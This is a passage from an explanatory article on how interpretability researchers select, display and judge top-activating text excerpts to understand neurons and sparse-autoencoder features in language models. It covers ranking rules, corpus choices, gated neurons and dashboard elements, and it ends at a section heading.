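# Top-activating text examples as a way to interpret neural features: how they are chosen, shown and judged

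## Features, activations and the reasoning behind the method

A top-activating text example is an excerpt on which one unit inside a language model takes one of its highest values. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, collect these excerpts to find out what the unit responds to. They run a large corpus through the model, record the unit's value at every position, keep the excerpts with the highest values, colour each word by the unit's value there, and look for what the excerpts have in common. If the twenty strongest excerpts all come from recipes, researchers would naturally guess that the unit has something to do with recipes.

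Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. With an older tool, the probing classifier, a researcher chooses a property in advance, such as sentence length, and trains a small model to predict it from the network's internal values. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a fixed list of properties can miss anything else the network has learned. Collecting the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly requires no such list. Most of the method's problems arise because these excerpts are a tiny sample, chosen for their extreme activations.

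### Tokens, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use as input.

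In the standard design, an MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each entry of the vector between the two matrix multiplications is a neuron, and its value at a given token is its activation there. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as firing when that value is positive. Because attention has already mixed in information from other tokens, the same word can produce a high activation in one sentence and none in another, so researchers collect excerpts rather than single words.

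Many recent models compute each neuron's activation as a product of two terms, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each such neuron as two features, one per sign. This means there are two lists of top excerpts to read for each neuron.

A layer's vector of n numbers is also a point in an n-dimensional space, the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed vector v, and the activation along it is the inner product of v with the layer's vector x, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A neuron is the special case in which v has a one in a single place and zeros everywhere else. Whether neurons deserve more attention than other directions depends on the part of the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022)
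argues that they don't in the word embeddings, the vectors with which a network first represents words. If one applies any invertible transformation to the embeddings and undoes it in the weights that follow, the network behaves identically, although every axis now means something else. The axes of the residual stream have no special status either. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions and somewhat favours representations that line up with individual neurons.

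The word "feature" has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, a feature is any unit or direction whose activation can be read at each token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" similarly broadly, for any single-valued function of the network's input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the strict sense, in which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and influence the model's behaviour with respect to it. The loose sense suits top-activating excerpts better, because the excerpts are meant to help determine whether a feature has a meaning at all.

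### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is polysemantic when it fires on several kinds of input that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Superposition is when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, and any one neuron contributes to many of them.

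This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions this way causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too.

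Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on the first kind, the model predicts that quarter of cases correctly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The model therefore predicts better when its neuron fires on two unrelated kinds of input, even though it has no superposition.

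Researchers in 2026 again disagree about how far neurons can be read directly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), whose results date from 2024, supports the usual view that randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than learned features. But Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the field gave up on neurons too early, as do Arora, Wu and colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

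### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The usual answer to polysemantic neurons has been to look for better directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few out of many learned features. Bricken and colleagues compute the activation of feature i as

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

The encoder first subtracts a fixed baseline vector b_d from the model's activation vector x at some token. It multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W_e, which has one row per feature, to get a number for each feature that measures how well the vector matches its row. It then adds each feature's bias from b_e and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a feature's match is 3.2 and its bias is −1, its activation is 2.2. If the match is only 0.7,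 the sum is −0.3, so the activation is zero.

The other half of the SAE tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the unit-length direction of feature i, and b is a bias. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and the penalty drives most activations to exactly zero. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise, as Barez and colleagues describe, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

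Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors and learned sets of 512 to 131,072 features, studying one set of 4,096 most closely. The training objective does not include meaning, so researchers can only hope that each learned feature will stand for one recognisable thing. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) also calls this a hope. SAE features have index numbers but no names, and for most of them, people look first at the excerpts that activate them most strongly.

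### From image patches to coloured text

The practice took its present shape in work on image networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran a validation set of photographs through an image classifier. For each of a random selection of its feature maps (learned filters, each applied across the whole image), they displayed the nine strongest activations instead of only the strongest. Next to each image patch, they printed a projection of the activation back into pixels, which showed the structures in the patch that had caused it. For one map in the fifth layer, the nine patches appeared to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have kept comparing the foreground objects.

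The 2013 paper *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* outlined in white the part of each image that could affect the unit's activation, and printed the activation in the corner as a fraction of the maximum. Displays of language-model features still use much the same elements.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the method down as a formula. Let φ(x) be a layer's activation vector for image x, let I be a set of images the network did not train on, and let e_i be the axis of unit i. The researcher inspects the images

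x′ = arg max over x in I of ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

or those that come close to the maximum. Written like this, the formula invites an obvious substitution, and they made it: replace e_i with a random direction v. On handwritten digits and on photographs, the images that came top for random directions seemed to share properties just as the images for single units did. They concluded that the meaning sits in the space as a whole and that individual units have no special claim to it.

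*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured how well a unit's top images fitted a common theme, instead of relying on the researcher's eye. Paid online workers saw the 60 segmented images that most strongly activated a unit. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. Each set included three images with strongly negative scores to check that the workers were paying attention. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. The other 40% or so fell short even though the test was generous, since each worker judged the images against a theme they had just made up to fit them.

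In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the matching of units to concepts. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly at pixel level. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, marked the image regions above it, and compared these with the labelled regions for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two sets of regions covered. A unit counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04, a lenient cutoff.

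They then used this measure to test random directions again. They randomly rotated the 256 units of a layer in an image network, a reversible change that loses no information, and found that 80% fewer distinct concepts had a matching unit. This need not contradict Szegedy and colleagues, whose test was easier to pass. The images that most activate a random direction may well look alike to a person without matching any particular labelled concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reported that hidden units in the later, fully connected layers tended to respond to several different concepts, a property that later became widely known as polysemanticity.

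Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. The networks had memory cells, whose values change from character to character, and the researchers printed passages with every character coloured by the value of one cell, from red for −1 to blue for +1. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and decayed until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as the code was indented more deeply. The quotation cell kept its state over about 230 characters, although the training method could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100. An advantage of these displays over a list of maxima is that the reader can see the cell switch off as well as on.

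Researchers then combined the ranking used for images with the colouring used for text and applied both to transformers. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the interpretation by having GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on text that strongly activated it. The same procedure worked almost unchanged for SAE features because it only requires one number per token to sort by.

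### The inference and its five assumptions

The step from excerpts to meaning is short. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, state it as their own starting intuition, before showing that the pattern can change with the corpus. Written out, it goes:

- The excerpts on which the feature fires most strongly share property P.
- So the feature responds to P.

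The conclusion contains two claims, that P is present when the feature fires (specificity) and that the feature fires when P is present (sensitivity). A list sorted by activation can lend some support to the first but very little to the second, because it leaves out texts that have P but don't activate the feature.

Even the first claim does not follow from the premise alone. Suppose the twenty strongest excerpts for a feature all contain a phrase like "two cups of flour", and a reader labels the feature "recipes". That label is a sound account of the feature only if five further things are true.

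1. The corpus covers what the feature responds to. The excerpts are the strongest in the corpus, which need not be anywhere near the strongest possible. If the feature fires hardest on laboratory protocols and the corpus has none, recipes may come top, and nothing in the list will hint at what is missing. Bau and colleagues admitted the same limit for images: a unit tuned to a concept absent from Broden gets a poor score however clean it is.

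2. What holds at the top of the activation range holds below it. The range runs from just above zero to the highest value observed, and a feature may fire on many thousands of tokens of which the reader sees twenty. Weak activations could come from recipes too, or from shopping lists, or from something with no connection to food. If superposition is real, interference gives a specific reason to expect some of the last kind, at least in neurons.

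3. The shared pattern is more than chance or corpus habit would produce. Every ranking has a top, including a ranking by a direction that means nothing. In a corpus full of cookery sites, recipes will turn up in a lot of lists. "These excerpts have something in common" is therefore only half an observation, and the other half is how often excerpts chosen some other way have as much in common.

4. The reader has picked the right property out of several that coincide. Text with "two cups of flour" in it is usually a recipe. It also contains a number, a unit of measurement, a baking ingredient and quite likely an instruction, and the feature might depend on any of these or on some combination. The choice includes how broad to make the description: "recipes", "quantities" and "flour" all fit the same twenty excerpts and make very different predictions about the next one. The background grass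 in Zeiler and Fergus's patches is this problem in picture form.

5. What makes the feature fire tells us what it does in the network. Excerpts show the input side only. A feature that fires on "cups" in recipes might serve mainly to make "of" more likely as the next token, or later layers might hardly use it. Bricken and colleagues list the conditions under which a feature is active and its downstream effects as two separate things to interpret, and ask that the two interpretations be consistent. Finding out about the effects takes an intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature's activation and measures what happens to the output.

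## How the excerpts are chosen

Researchers have to decide what text to search, how to rank it and how much of the ranking to keep. They often base these choices on available memory and computing time, but the choices also determine which texts can appear in the list and how typical those texts are of all the text that activates the feature.

### The search, step by step

1. Pick a corpus, preferably one close to the text on which the model trained.
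2. Cut it into contexts, which are stretches of text that go through the model separately, usually all of the same length.
3. Run the model on each context and record every feature's activation at every token.
4. For each feature, reduce the context to one number, its score.
5. Keep a running list of the k highest-scoring contexts for each feature. If a new context beats the lowest score on the list, it takes that place.
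6. Once the corpus runs out, sort each list and remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
7. Crop each remaining context to a window around the token with the highest activation.

The running list gives the same result as sorting all the scores but needs far less storage. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, researchers ran 4 million segments of 128 tokens through the model and kept the top 32 for each of its 458,752 MLP neurons. Storing one score per neuron and segment would have required about 1.8 trillion numbers, while the finished lists have fewer than 15 million entries. During the search they stored only each segment's position in the corpus, not its text. The job took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

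Keeping only the top k examples discards the rest, so anyone who later wants to see moderate activations has to run the corpus through the model again. This is less of a problem for sparse features, which are zero on most tokens, because researchers can store every nonzero activation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that this took about 12 GB per layer for 24 million tokens.

### Reducing a text to one number

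The usual score is the highest activation anywhere in the text. In the notation of Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the list consists of the m inputs for which this maximum is largest. If a(d, t) is the feature's activation at token t of text d, then

score(d) = max over t of a(d, t)

Researchers could also take the mean over all tokens, or the activation at one position that they fix in advance. Here are three invented excerpts of four tokens each:

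| Excerpt | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Third token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0, 7, 6, 0 | 7 | 3.25 | 6 | 0 |

The maximum ranks them A, C, B. The mean ranks them B, C, A, which is exactly the reverse.

Ranking excerpts by their maximum activation works well for features that fire on particular tokens, such as a certain word or a closing bracket. The mean is better for features that stay active through a whole passage, such as German text or legal prose, because the maximum can mislead. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 throughout any German text but reaches 9 on a few English surnames. Excerpts with those surnames will fill the top of a list ranked by maximum, although nearly all the feature's activity is on German.

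The length of a text also affects its score. The mean favors short texts, since a single activation of 9 gives a mean of 2.25 over four tokens but only 0.07 over 128. The maximum has the opposite bias, because a longer text has more tokens on which a high value might occur. Cutting the corpus into contexts of equal length removes both biases.

In the Llama-3-8B collection, segments were ranked only by the activation at their 96th token, and each excerpt kept that token with the 32 before it and the 31 after. This way, every ranked token has plenty of text before it and is in the middle of its excerpt. But the method wastes a lot of computation, because the model processed 512 million tokens and only 4 million of them were ranked. If a neuron responds to something very rare, that thing may never appear at exactly the 96th token.

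All three rules give each context one score, so a context can appear only once in a list. If researchers ranked tokens instead, excerpt B could appear four times.

### How much text

The corpora searched for examples range from about 0.3 million tokens to more than 10 billion. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) searched 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting neurons, used slightly more than 20 million. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page, or dashboard, for each of many features, lists the corpus behind each page, and these corpora also vary widely. Most of the texts come from general collections for training language models, such as the Pile, RedPajama-v2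 and Dolma.

| Source | Model | Text | Contexts | Tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Apertus-8B | mainly the Pile | 10,000 of 32 tokens | 0.3 million |
| Neuronpedia | Olmo 3 32B | the Pile | 16,384 of 128 tokens | 2.1 million |
| Neuronpedia | Gemma 2 9B | the Pile | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million |
| Neuronpedia | Pythia-70M | the Pile | 32,768 of 128 tokens | 4.2 million |
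| Neuronpedia | Gemma 2 2B | the Pile | 36,864 of 128 tokens | 4.7 million |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens each | 10 million |
| Gerstner and Schütze | OLMo-7B | Dolma | 45,734 of up to 1,024 tokens | 20 million |
| Neuronpedia | Gemma 3 12B | chat conversations | 238,145 of 512 tokens | 122 million |

Choi and colleagues used more text than any of these. They combined a million chat conversations with a 10-billion-token sample of web text, because the model they studied had trained on web text and then learned to chat, and some of its behaviour might appear on only one kind of text.

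If the number of excerpts stays fixed, a larger corpus makes the list more extreme. A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it fires. Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.429% for one feature of Gemma 2 2B, which means about 20,000 firings on 4.7 million tokens. The peak activations in a list of 20 excerpts would then come from roughly the top 0.1% of firings. With ten times the text, they would come from roughly the top 0.01%, and the reader would learn even less about the feature's ordinary activations.

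Rare features have the opposite problem. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing texts that activate a chosen feature, left out features that fire on fewer than 0.001% or more than 2% of tokens, to avoid ones that are never on or always on. A feature at the lower limit would fire about 21 times in the 2.1 million tokens behind the Olmo dashboard, so a "top 20" list would be a nearly complete record of its firings. For a common feature, the same list would show only the top of its activation range. A reader can't tell the two kinds of list apart without checking the feature's density.

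### Features that never fire

A feature that never fires on the corpus has no top-activating examples. Researchers call such features dead, but whether a feature counts as dead depends a lot on what text they tried. Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE with about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, in contexts of 256 tokens. About 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired.

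Changing the context length or the dataset made many of them fire. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. With 256-token contexts from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training text, only 1% never fired, and the share with fewer than 200 firings fell to 15%. So most of the features that looked dead fire on text that the first search didn't include. In a smaller SAE for the same model, with about 16,000 features, only around 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

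Context length matters because some features depend on much earlier text. A feature that depends on text 500 tokens earlier cannot fire in a 256-token context, however large the corpus. Many public dashboards have this limitation. The Neuronpedia page for Gemma 2 2B lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the SAE and 128 for the texts the site searched.

Small corpora also leave many lists short. Van der Ben and colleagues wanted about 250 active features per model, counting a feature as active if its highest activation passed a threshold. They drew 300 features at random for Pythia-160M, but needed 2,000 for Apertus-8B. On the Pile, 258 of the Pythia features had at least one activating sequence, but only 143 had the ten that the researchers wanted for writing a description. The other 115 had one to nine. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of corpus also creates a small selection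 bias, because it determines which features they can score.

Even a feature with a reported density of zero may fire often enough to fill a list of 20 examples. Neuronpedia shows a density of 0.000% for one feature of Gemma 3 12B. With rounding to three decimals and a corpus of 122 million tokens, that feature could fire anywhere from zero to about 600 times.

### The first token

In many transformers, the internal values at the first position of a context are far larger than at any other position, whatever the text. This position usually holds a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS). *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) plots the largest values in each layer of 18 models, with and without BOS in the input.

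If texts are ranked by their maximum activation, a large value on the first token can ruin the list. Suppose every text in the corpus begins with the same marker, and the feature's activation on it is 40, higher than on any other token. Every text would then score 40, and the list would contain whichever texts the software happened to keep, though a reader might still find a theme in them.

Leaving the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) position out of the ranking fixes this. Paulo and colleagues discarded BOS activations when they interpreted the Gemma features, after hearing that the SAEs had not been trained on them. Feature activations mean very little at a position the SAE was not trained on. Ranking excerpts by their activation at the 96th token also avoids the problem.

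Chat formats add more fixed text to the inputs. Choi and colleagues put the same 30-token opening of Llama's chat format before every web text so that the model would treat it as a user's message, which left 65 tokens of web text in each 95-token input. For 109 neurons, at least one of the candidate descriptions mentioned a special formatting token. A neuron may well respond to formatting, but adding the same formatting to every text should also make it appear more often in the lists of top-activating excerpts.

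### Repeats and cropping

Web corpora contain many copies of the same licence notices, menus and cookie warnings. If a feature fires most strongly on one of these, a raw top 20 may be twenty copies of one excerpt, which the reader could mistake for twenty separate examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which works from Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, treats two snippets as duplicates if they differ only in spacing or capital letters, and keeps up to 12 distinct ones per feature. A notice that appears with two different dates would still count as two texts. Collecting more excerpts than needed is sensible, because removing duplicates from a list of exactly k leaves fewer than k.

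Comparing texts to find duplicates cannot remove every kind of repetition. *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples*, a dataset on the Hugging Face website, has 64 ranked windows for each neuron, each 16 tokens long. For the first neuron of the first layer, the top two windows come from different texts, one of which starts with "the Arc de Tri". In both, the peak is on the token "Tri", with an activation of exactly 2.478516. Pythia models run attention and the MLP side by side, so a neuron in the first layer receives only the token itself, without context. Every "Tri" in the corpus therefore ties for first place. A list full of them would be accurate, but the second excerpt would add nothing to the first, and the list would not show which token activates the neuron most strongly after "Tri".

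Some researchers also filter excerpts by length. *Circuit Insights* removed the shortest and longest 5% of sentences, which were mostly single words, single characters and a few outliers. This makes the lists easier to read, but a feature that responds to isolated characters would lose its best excerpts.

The last step is cropping, which affects only what the reader sees. SAEVerbalizer keeps up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. One of Neuronpedia's methods for generating descriptions uses 24 tokens around it, while Paulo and colleagues used 32-token excerpts in which the activating tokens could be anywhere. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so cropping can hide earlier text that contributed to the peak, but nothing after the peak can have contributed to it. Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope sensibly shows the text up to the peak and only two tokens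 beyond it. This makes some excerpts very long, and they plan to shorten them.

Paulo and colleagues chose 32-token excerpts because longer ones would mean either using fewer of them or using a more expensive model to read them. They expect their method to do badly on features that are active over longer contexts, since 32 tokens often won't include the relevant text.

### Why gated neurons need four lists

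Ranking by the largest positive activation made sense for older language models, whose neurons had little or no negative output. Researchers call the newer kind, whose activation is a product of two terms, gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the most common version, SwiGLU:

a = Swish(x_gate) · x_in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

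The neuron has two input weight vectors, and x_gate and x_in are their inner products with the vector that enters the layer. Either number can be positive or negative. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. For slightly negative numbers it gives a slightly negative result, which never falls below about −0.28. This leads to four cases:

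| x_gate | x_in | Activation | Possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | large |
| positive | negative | negative | large |
| negative | positive | negative | at most 0.28 times the size of x_in |
| negative | negative | positive | at most 0.28 times the size of x_in |

If x_gate is 3 and x_in is 2, Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. If x_gate is −1 and x_in is −2, Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so the activation is about 0.54. Both activations are positive, but the first comes from two positive inputs and the second from two negative ones. If all examples are ranked together by activation, the second kind will rarely appear among the top examples.

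A common practice is to make one list of excerpts for positive activations and another for negative ones. Choi and colleagues did this, as did *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), with 20 excerpts for each sign. Two lists are better than one ranked by absolute size, because Gerstner and Schütze found in their 2025 case studies that the largest activation of one sign was often much bigger than the largest of the other, so a single list would often have shown only one sign. But two lists still leave out most cases where the gate is negative.

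GLUScope keeps a separate list of 16 excerpts for each of the four combinations, with no text repeated within a list, and records how often each combination occurs. Gerstner and Schütze show the benefit with neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output weights correspond closely to the word "again", but the excerpts in the two lists with the largest values have nothing to do with that word. When the gate and x_in are both positive, the activation reaches 3.48 and the excerpts have no obvious pattern. The strongest excerpt peaks on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". When the gate is positive and x_in is negative, which happens 67.7% of the time, the activation goes as low as −5.12, and the next word is usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead".

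The connection appears only when both numbers are negative, which happens 17.34% of the time. In those excerpts "again" is often the next word, or at least a plausible one, as after "once". The activation never exceeds 1.58 there, so an ordinary list of the largest positive values would have missed these excerpts. The size limit in the table also shows that a small product can come from a large input. To reach 1.58 with a negative gate, x_in must be below about −5.6.

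We can't tell from one neuron how often the fourth list matters. For their 2025 case studies, Gerstner and Schütze picked six neurons from the last few layers, including this one, because they expected them to be interpretable. Still, this neuron is a clear counterexample to the idea that the strongest activations are the most informative.

Which list counts as positive is partly convention, because flipping the signs of a neuron's x_in weights and output weights together swaps the positive and negative lists without changing the model's behaviour. In the 2025 paper, the same neuron's "again" excerpts have negative activations. Anyone comparing lists from two tools should first check whether their sign conventions match.

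### Sampling from the whole range

Everything so far concerns the top of the ranking. Researchers who also want to see weaker activations have three main alternatives:

- **Interval sampling** divides the activation range into bands of equal width and draws the same number of excerpts from each.
- **Quantile sampling** divides the firings into bands that each hold an equal number of them, and draws the same number of excerpts from each. With ten bands, these are deciles.
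- **Random sampling** draws from all the firings with equal probability.

The difference between the first two is larger than it sounds. The table uses an invented feature that fires 1,000 times, with a maximum activation of 10 and, as is typical, mostly weak activations. It shows how many excerpts, on average, come from each part of the range when a researcher draws ten in all, using five bands for interval and quantile sampling.

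| Activation | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 6–8 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | 900 | 70 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Top ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Interval sampling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quantile sampling | 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Random sampling | 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Quantile and random sampling give the same averages and differ only in that quantile sampling depends less on chance. It guarantees that at least eight of the ten excerpts come from the lowest part of the range, because the four lowest bands of 200 firings all lie there. Neither method is likely to include anything above 6. Interval sampling covers the range evenly but gives a very distorted picture of how often each level occurs, since a firing between 8 and 10 is 300 times as likely to be sampled as one below 2.

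Interval sampling helps show whether a feature's meaning changes as its activation rises, while quantile and random sampling help show what the feature is usually doing when it fires. Paulo and colleagues report that top excerpts tend to produce narrow descriptions and that samples from every decile can produce descriptions that are too broad.

In interval sampling for a JumpReLU SAE, the bands should start at the feature's threshold instead of at zero. Each feature in this type of SAE has a learned threshold, and any value below it becomes zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports thresholds from 201 to 5,198 in one layer of an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, with a median of 339. The median activation of a firing feature is 518. If a feature with the median threshold has a maximum of 1,800, and a researcher counts ten equal bands from zero, the first band will be empty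 and the second nearly empty.

There are also compromises between taking only the top excerpts and sampling the whole range of activations. To test how much the choice of excerpts matters, Van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly drew ten at random from the top 100. They had 10,000 sequences to search, so this pool is the top 1%, and it includes every activating sequence for a feature that fires in fewer than 1% of them. *Circuit Insights* used both approaches, drawing excerpts from the top percentile of 2.3 billion tokens and by quantile from 24 million. This is reasonable because finding extreme activations takes a lot of text, while 24 million tokens are enough to show a feature's typical activations unless it is very rare.

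Random sampling in this sense draws only from places where the feature fires, whereas a random excerpt can come from anywhere in the corpus, regardless of activation. A sparse feature will almost never fire on a random excerpt. Researchers need such non-activating texts mainly to test descriptions. One test on Neuronpedia, from the research group EleutherAI, uses ten contexts from each of ten quantiles and 100 on which the feature doesn't fire.

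## How the excerpts are displayed

Researchers usually read the excerpts on a dashboard that also shows a few statistics about the feature. Most of these dashboards are modelled on the browser that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. Callum McDougall wrote an open-source reproduction of it, and Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024) extends his code to make pages for Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, most features on the site have a dashboard in this style. The layout matters because the same excerpts can suggest different descriptions of a feature depending on how much text surrounds each one and how the page colours the text.

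### The parts of a feature page

The excerpts take up most of the page. In the 2023 browser, each token on which the feature fires has an orange background. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shades tokens from white, for no activation, to orange, for the strongest. The excerpts printed in the paper come from each feature's top 20, and readers can click on the feature's ID to see a larger random sample.

Other groups of excerpts come from lower in the activation range. Bricken and colleagues choose them by interval sampling, so the middle token of an excerpt in "interval 5" has about half the activation of the middle token of an excerpt in "interval 0", the top group.

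A histogram shows how many tokens have each level of activation, usually leaving out the zeros. Weak activations are so common that the strong ones can be almost invisible, so Bricken and colleagues also plot a version that weights each firing by its activation. The invented feature from the previous section fires 1,000 times, with 900 activations below 2 and three above 8. If each firing is in the middle of its band, weighting reduces the weak firings' share of the histogram from 90% to 70% and raises the share of the strongest three from 0.3% to about 2%.

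The page also gives the feature's density, which is the fraction of tokens it fires on. A very high or very low density is a sign that the feature may be hard to interpret. Bloom (2024) writes in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that features firing on more than one token in 100 generally seem uninterpretable. Bricken and colleagues found that 292 of the 4,096 features they studied most closely fired on fewer than one token in a million, and they could interpret almost no features that rare.

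Next comes a list of output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Bricken and colleagues estimate a feature's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its direction d_i by the weights that lead to the output:

w_i = d_i W_down π L W_unembed

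W_down is the second matrix of the MLP, and W_unembed turns the residual stream into logits. π removes the mean and L rescales, which together approximate a normalisation step. The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers.

The list of tokens a feature most promotes can help explain the feature when its excerpts don't. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. Its most promoted tokens include "her", "she" and "herself", so it seems to prepare the model to write about a woman.

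But the lists vary a lot in quality. On one Neuronpedia page, for a feature in layer 11, all ten promoted tokens are variants of "density". On another, for a feature in the first layer of Pythia-70M, the list starts with "igan", "Usage" and "anatomy", although a model described the feature as references to "examples" and "samples". The formula ignores everything later layers do with a feature, so it works better for Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer than for the early layers of a deeper model.

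Many pages also have a description written by a model, but it's better to read the excerpts first. Neuronpedia gives one GPT-2 feature two descriptions, "references to physical objects or locations" and "themes related to political commentary and social issues". Neither has a score, and the tokens the feature promotes are mostly dashes and other punctuation.

### What changes when the feature is removed

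The 2023 browser also underlines tokens to show how the feature affects the model's predictions. To produce the underlines for an excerpt, Bricken and colleagues:

1. Run the model on the whole context up to the MLP and compute the feature's activation at each token.
2. Replace each MLP activation vector x with x − f_i(x) d_i, which takes out the feature's contribution.
3. Run the rest of the model and record how much the log-probability of each token in the text changes.

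A blue underline means the token became less likely, so the feature had helped to predict it. A red underline means the token became more likely.

The shading and the underline usually fall on different tokens, because the model uses each token to predict the next one. Suppose the text is A B C, the feature fires only on B, and removing the feature makes the model less likely to predict C. Then B has the orange background and C has the blue underline.

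Underlines can correct a reader's first impression. One feature in the 2023 study responds to DNA sequences, but it also fires on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT". From the shading alone, this looks like a mistake, because those characters are not DNA. The underlines show that removing the feature makes the letters after the hyphen harder to predict, so the feature was already useful at the punctuation. In another excerpt, removing a feature that responds to Arabic script made every Arabic token less likely and the full stop more likely.

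This display shows what a feature does in the network more directly than anything else on a dashboard. But it needs a separate run for each feature, which takes little compute in a one-layer model and much more for millions of features in a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* relies heavily on steering, in which researchers set a feature to a chosen value and read what the model then writes.

### The colour scale

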